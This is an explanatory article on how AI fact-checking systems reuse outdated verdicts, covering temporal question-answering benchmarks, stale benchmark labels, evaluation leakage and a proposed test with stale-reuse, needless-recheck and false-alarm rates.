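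Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming some of the same posts. X displayed none of them, because its scoring code excludes notes that call a post "not misleading". X paused ratings-based statuses for such notes in March 2022, saying that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It resumed the statuses later that year but has not restored the "helpful" status, though it says it plans to. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of ratings for the confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

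Professional fact-checkers rarely publish "true" verdicts. In a collection of 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations, 8% were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, is the exception, with 73.7% rated "true".

The 51.4% is a rough estimate of how often people doubt true claims, because it relies on Grok's judgment. When Wack and Warren had a second AI system check a sample, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between half and 8%, though fact-checkers have good reasons to focus on falsehoods.

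In a store of verdicts, an outdated "refuted" lasts longer than an outdated "supported". Fact-checkers have a reason to write about a true claim that has become false if people keep repeating it. But once a false claim becomes true, repeating it is no longer a problem, so often nobody publishes a new verdict and a claim-matching system keeps finding the old one. The absence of a newer fact-check is therefore weak evidence that a "refuted" verdict still holds. For any claim whose truth can change, the system should look for the official figure, the current law or ordinary news reports instead.

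### One changed law, step by step

Take the invented state ban on riding electric scooters on pavements, which an appeals court restored on March 3, 2026. In April, a fact-checking site rates "Scooters are legal on pavements in this state" as false, and its AI judge stores "refuted". On December 1, the legislature repeals the ban, with effect from January 1, 2027. The site should then do the following:

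1. On December 1, give the stored verdict an end date of January 1 and add the coming change to the top of the article. Leave the rating alone, because the claim is still false for another month.
2. On January 1, confirm that the repeal took effect, since a court could have blocked it. Run a new check with the repealing act as evidence, and store "supported" from that date.
3. Change the article's rating to "Outdated" and put both periods beside it: false from March 3 to December 31, 2026, and true from January 1, 2027. Change the headline, the summary and the machine-readable rating at the same time, because other systems copy those parts. Keep the same web address.
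4. Publish a short new verdict of "true", so that a search for the claim finds something newer than the April article.
5. Follow the dependency links to verdicts that relied on the ban, such as "police can fine people for riding on the pavement", and recheck them.
6. Notify the platforms that attached the April verdict to posts, and any sites that republished it. Send a correction to users who received "refuted" on or after January 1. Those who asked in the summer got the right answer, although subscribers may want to know that the law has changed.
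7. Keep the April article, its rating, the version of the law it cited and the time of every change.

The platforms also need to know which posts the change affects, because a blanket removal of the April label would be wrong.

| Post | What the platform should do |
|---|---|
| "Scooters are legal on pavements here", posted in July 2026 | Keep the "false" label and add the dates of the ban |
| "Scooters are legal on pavements here", posted in January 2027 | Remove any label, because the post is true |
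| "Scooters are banned from pavements here", posted in July 2026 | Add a note that this was right until December 31 |

Community Notes has a data field for the last post, but X wouldn't display the note.

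## Testing a system for stale verdicts

In the scooter example, the site corrects its verdict because somebody notices the repeal. But a system can miss such a change for months, since a stale verdict looks like any other. To measure how often this happens, a designer needs claims whose truth changed on a known date, and has to ask the system about them before and after that date. Most published tests that involve time instead measure whether a model can answer a question correctly for a given date.

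### Question sets that vary the date

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with recorded answers. Four early ones each vary a different aspect of time.

| Benchmark | What varies | A question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (2021) | The period named in the question | Which club did a player belong to in 2005, and which in 2010? |
| SituatedQA (2021) | The date or place from which someone asks | Who is the prime minister, for a reader in Canada in 2014? |
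| RealTimeQA (2022) | The questions themselves, with new ones from the news each week | Who won this week's election? |
| FreshQA (2023) | How fast the answer changes, from never to within a year | Who is the richest person in the world? |

Newer benchmarks also give the model a document from the wrong date. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations from the public database Wikidata. In one task, the question is about a past date and the model gets a paragraph about the present, for example one naming the current president. In another, the question is about the end of 2024 and the paragraph describes an earlier time. The table shows the percentage of exact answers for four of the 15 models.

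| Model | Past question, newer paragraph | Current question, outdated paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.4 | 22.4 |

All of these models are old now. Compared with scores for the same dates without the paragraph, newer paragraphs lowered five models' scores by an average of 47.7%, and outdated ones by 18.2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are better at noticing old text than text from the future. The smaller drop may also be due to training data. GPT-4o's end in October 2023, so it would answer fewer questions about the end of 2024 correctly even without the paragraph, and its score would have less room to fall.

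The researchers' most useful result for a fact-checker is that GPT-4o was misled by the newer paragraphs more often when the dates were removed from them. The share of its answers that came from the paragraph instead of the right period rose from 14.6% to 39.6%.

*HoH* (2025) tests the search step too. It has 96,124 question-answer pairs and a mock search engine with 219,463 current and historical documents. The mock engine lets a tester rerun an experiment on the same pages, which a live search engine doesn't allow. The paper's main finding is that outdated pages often lead models to give confident wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined to answer.

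A multiple-choice test can miss stale verdicts. *When Facts Change* (2025) introduces evolveQA, a set of 922 question-answer pairs drawn from dated reports on two cloud computing services and on disease outbreaks. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often gave the outdated answer in their own words but picked the current one from a list of choices. A designer should therefore test a judge in the format it will use with readers.

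Scoring only the answer also misses wrong dates. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scores eight models with and without requiring correct dates, and finds that many answers marked correct contain wrong ones. In a verdict store, a wrong start or end date does harm later, when the system uses it to decide whether to reuse the verdict.

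### LiveFact

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of claims, so it comes closer to fact-checking. It adds news events every month, and the first round covers 737 events from November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about them, and people checked the claims and labels. The model being tested judges each claim three times, using the evidence available three days before the event made headlines, on the day, and three days after.

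Each claim has two labels. One gives its final status as real, fake or ambiguous. The other gives the verdict the evidence supports at a given time, so a claim that later proves true may be "ambiguous" three days before the headline. At that stage, 3,698 of the claims were ambiguous. Six days later only 1,489 were, so the right verdict had changed for at least half the claims.

The table gives scores against the second label for five of the 18 models in the main results. The last row is for a program that always answers "ambiguous".

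| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | Macro-F1, 3 days before | Accuracy, 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 33.5 | 69.4 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 |

No model beat the constant answer on accuracy before the event. Xu and colleagues point out this weakness of accuracy and therefore report macro-F1. But they still use accuracy to judge which models recognise missing evidence, subtracting each model's accuracy on the final labels from its accuracy on the second labels. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest difference, at 38 points. A program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a difference of 51 points, so a large difference may only mean that a model often answers "ambiguous". Macro-F1 is the better guide, and GPT-5.2 scored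 highest on it. Newer models have since replaced both GPT models in the table.

LiveFact's evidence consists of page titles, source names and dates, without the articles. This makes the test easier than real fact-checking because there is less to misread, but also harder because headlines leave out most of the facts.

### What these benchmarks leave out

A system could do well on all of these benchmarks and still give stale verdicts, because the model answers every question afresh, so the tests can't show whether a system would have reused an old verdict instead of checking again. They also don't count unnecessary checks. FreshCache's benchmark covers reuse, but it counts changed web pages instead of changed verdicts.

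Changed answers are also an unreliable sign of changed verdicts. When the unemployment rate moved from 4.2% to 4.1%, the verdict on "US unemployment is 4.0%" stayed "refuted", but a test based on changed answers would penalise a system for reusing that verdict.

LiveFact already has most of the material to test verdict reuse. A tester could store a system's verdict from three days before an event and ask about the same claim three days after it. The score would show whether the system replaced its outdated "ambiguous" verdict.

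### The tests go stale too

A benchmark's recorded answers are stored judgments, so they can become outdated too. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and a search program to look up the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. The last column of the table below is the product of the two before it.

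| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among those | Outdated answers in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Between 1% and 9% of each benchmark is outdated. Jiang and colleagues call the outdated portion considerable, which is true only of the time-sensitive questions. Some of the cases counted as outdated are search errors, since reviewers found the search program's answer right for only 89.5% of a sample.

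The 63.8% figure for outdated answers in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is too high. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of the recorded answers to those questions were outdated, it would have lost points for giving the current answer on at least 41.6% of them (77.8 + 63.8 − 100). The reported share is 17.1%, which is possible only if at most about 39% of the recorded answers were outdated. The language model that compared the answers may have treated differently worded answers as different.

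Across the eight models and five benchmarks, models lost points for giving current answers on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, these questions make up about 4.5% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Newer models lose the most points because they give the current answer more often.

### Outdated and undated labels in fact-checking data

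AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, may have the same problem. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, gave three language models newer evidence from Google's AI search for AVeriTeC's 500 test claims. For 57 claims, all three models gave the same verdict, which contradicted the recorded label. The researchers attribute these cases to evidence in the collection that was outdated or lacked context. They found 73 more such cases in the collection CoverBench and 245 in FACTors.

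Some of the 57 labels are probably out of date. AVeriTeC marks "Ivermectin is a treatment for coronavirus" as having conflicting evidence, which was a reasonable verdict in 2020. Trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit.

But some labels in the group aren't stale. One claim, labeled "supported", is that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't protect the general public from the coronavirus. The models called the claim false because officials later reversed the advice, but the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said, so the label is right. Another claim, also labeled "supported", combined the count of 225,000 US deaths with an estimate that 160,000 of them were avoidable. Fact-checkers disputed that estimate at the time, so if the label is wrong, it was wrong from the start.

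After Eldifrawi and colleagues deleted the 57 claims, their system's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78% to 88%. Deleting any 57 wrong answers would have the same effect, because 390 correct answers are 78% of 500 and 88% of 443, so the gain is not evidence that the labels were wrong. Better evidence comes from three people who reviewed 100 of the 375 cases from all three collections and mostly preferred the newer evidence. But newer evidence can be better even when the old label is still right for its date.

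Undated claims cause similar trouble. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking system for text and images. They found several undated claims when they examined its errors on a collection called MOCHEG. One is that a company is developing a lab-grown chicken nugget made from feathers. It is labelled "not enough information" because Snopes could not say when the nuggets would reach shops, but lab-grown meat has since gone on sale in some countries. Others are that Oreos have a new Lady Gaga-themed cookie, that Al Gore's home uses far more energy than the average American one, and that Anthony Fauci will make millions from a new book.

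Braun and colleagues propose four remedies:

- add dates to the claims and labels
- leave out time-sensitive claims
- update the labels regularly
- check before each evaluation that the labels still hold

The best choice for a test of stale verdicts is to date each label, as JSFactCheckBench does. Leaving out time-sensitive claims would remove the only ones that matter here, and updating a label erases the old verdict, which the tester needs to recognise a stale answer. A dated label stays valid until somebody revises the underlying data.

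### Leakage

Leakage can also make a system look better in a test than it is. It happens when the system gets information from after the date it is supposed to judge from, and that information gives away the answer. For example, a tester asks a system to judge a claim as of March 2021, and the search returns a fact-check of that claim from April 2021.

Search engines' date filters let through many pages with later information, as the forecasting experiment by El Lahib and colleagues showed. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter filter. Their program drops search results that came out after the claim or have no clear date, and it applies the same rule when the model tries to open a page. It also blocks professional fact-checking sites. Dropping undated pages loses evidence, because many pages have no clear date. The program also can't detect an old page that has gained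 new text but still shows its original date.

Blocking fact-checking sites makes sense in a test of whether a system can judge a claim by itself. But a test of whether it reuses old verdicts needs those verdicts to be available, so the tester should allow verdicts published before the date of the question and block everything published after it.

A model's training data can also contain the answers to a test. AVeriTeC's claims date from 2021 or earlier, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it may include the published fact-checks. Braun and colleagues therefore collected 300 claims that fact-checkers reviewed after that month. Without search, GPT-4o got 62.1% right on AVeriTeC and 35.2% on the newer claims. The DEFAME system, which searches the web, scored about 70% on both.

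The drop in GPT-4o's score does not prove leakage. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 61% on AVeriTeC, so GPT-4o had shown hardly any knowledge on that set. On the newer claims, the same program would get 43%, more than GPT-4o did. The two sets also use different labels. The experiment does show that a search can make up for missing training data.

The standard defence against contamination is now to collect claims made after a model's cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that such claims are uncontaminated. A post from 2026 may repeat a rumour that fact-checkers settled in 2019. Braun and colleagues also note that some of their 300 claims may concern earlier events. Before using a "new" claim, a tester should search for older fact-checks of it with the matching tools that a fact-checking system uses.

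In another LiveFact check, a language model replaces the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and the tester compares scores on the original and renamed versions. A tested model that does much worse on the renamed version was probably relying on memory.

### A test of verdict reuse

The running example shows which claims to include. The table gives the right verdicts on either side of the December 4 jobs release.

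| Claim | December 3 | December 5 | What the claim tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "US unemployment is 4.0%" | refuted | supported | Reuse of a stale "refuted" |
| "US unemployment is 4.1%" | supported | refuted | Reuse of a stale "supported" |
| "US unemployment is below 5%" | supported | supported | Overreaction to a new figure that doesn't matter |
| "US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026" | supported | supported | Confusion of an old month with the current one |
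| "Smoking increases the risk of cancer" | supported | supported | Pointless rechecks of settled facts |

A tester could run it like this:

1. Collect changes with documented dates, such as statistical releases, laws that took effect, court rulings, resignations and transfers of athletes. Use only changes from well after the judge's knowledge cutoff.
2. For each change, write one claim whose verdict flips and one related claim whose verdict doesn't. The second kind does the same job as the date control in the study of internet standards, by exposing a system that objects to anything old. Include enough flips from "refuted" to "supported", since fact-checkers seldom publish those.
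3. Ask about every claim before the change, and let the system store its verdicts. Set aside any that are already wrong.
4. Ask again an hour, a day and a month after the change, partly in new words, so that the test covers matching too. Start each delay from a fresh copy of the store, because a recheck after an hour would otherwise refresh the verdict for the later questions.
5. Record whether the system reused a verdict or ran a new check, and what it answered.

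The tester can replay past changes with archived pages, but must then run the whole system on the simulated date, including the expiry times and the date in the judge's prompt. A live test is slower but has almost no leakage. A tester who asks just before a jobs report is released and again afterwards knows that neither the model nor the web contained the new figure the first time.

### Three rates

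The results give three rates:

- **Stale-reuse rate:** of the claims whose verdict changed, the share for which the system returned the old verdict without a new check.
- **Needless-recheck rate:** of the claims whose verdict did not change, the share that the system checked again.
- **False-alarm rate:** of the claims whose verdict did not change, the share for which the system replaced the correct verdict with a wrong one.

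The tester should also count the changed claims that the system rechecked but still got wrong. To a reader, these errors look the same as stale verdicts, but the fault is in the search or the judge, so a shorter expiry time won't fix them.

A system can easily score well on a single rate without performing well overall, as three invented systems illustrate. Each is tested on 300 claims whose truth has changed and 300 whose truth has not, and its judge makes a mistake in 5% of rechecks.

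| System | Stale-reuse rate | Needless-recheck rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses every verdict | 300 of 300 (100%) | 0 of 300 (0%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Rechecks every claim | 0 of 300 (0%) | 300 of 300 (100%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Uses expiry times and links to sources | 12 of 300 (4%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |

Half of the test claims changed, far more than in normal use. To estimate what readers would see, the tester has to weight the rates by how often correct verdicts change in normal use. Suppose the correct verdict has changed for 2% of claims by the time someone asks again. Out of 10,000 repeat questions, 200 would then concern changed claims and 9,800 unchanged ones.

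| System | Stale answers | False alarms | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses every verdict | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rechecks every claim | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| Uses expiry times and links to sources | 8 | 98 | 106 |

Failed rechecks of changed claims would add about 10 errors to each of the last two rows. With this judge, rechecking every claim produces more than twice as many wrong answers as never rechecking. If 10% of the verdicts had changed, rechecking every claim would do better, with about 500 wrong answers compared with 1,000 from always reusing the old verdicts.

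### How many claims the test needs

If a system has no stale reuse in 300 changed claims, its true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a system reuses no stale verdicts on 300 test claims, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its stale-reuse rate is below about 1%. With 30 claims, the limit is 9.5%. If the system fails on three of the 300, the estimated rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.6%.

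The formula assumes that failures are independent, but failures on claims about the same event aren't. If a system misses the December 4 release, it will probably get every claim about the current unemployment rate wrong. If the 300 claims come from only ten releases, and all the claims about a release pass or fail together, the test has ten independent results and the limit is 26%. So 30 claims about 30 separate changes are better evidence than 300 claims about ten.

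### What an average hides

Most claims that people check don't change from month to month, so a system can have excellent average accuracy and still fail on the claims that do. In an invented example, a tester asks a system about 1,000 claims a month after it saved verdicts on them.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Verdicts that changed | Stale answers | Stale share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
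| History and science | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Laws and office-holders | 70 | 4 | 2 | 3% |
| Prices, polls and monthly figures | 30 | 20 | 16 | 53% |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 1.8% |

The system returned a stale verdict for 18 of the 24 claims that had changed, a stale-reuse rate of 75%. A reader who asks about prices or polls gets an outdated answer more than half the time. Yet the designer could truthfully report that 98.2% of all answers were up to date, and adding another 9,000 claims about history to the test would bring the stale share below 0.2% without improving the system.

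The tester should report the three rates separately for each kind of claim and give the number of changed claims behind each rate. Starting from a list of known changes is better than sampling stored verdicts at random, because with 2.4% of claims changed, as in this example, the tester would have to draw 12,500 verdicts to get 300 changed claims.
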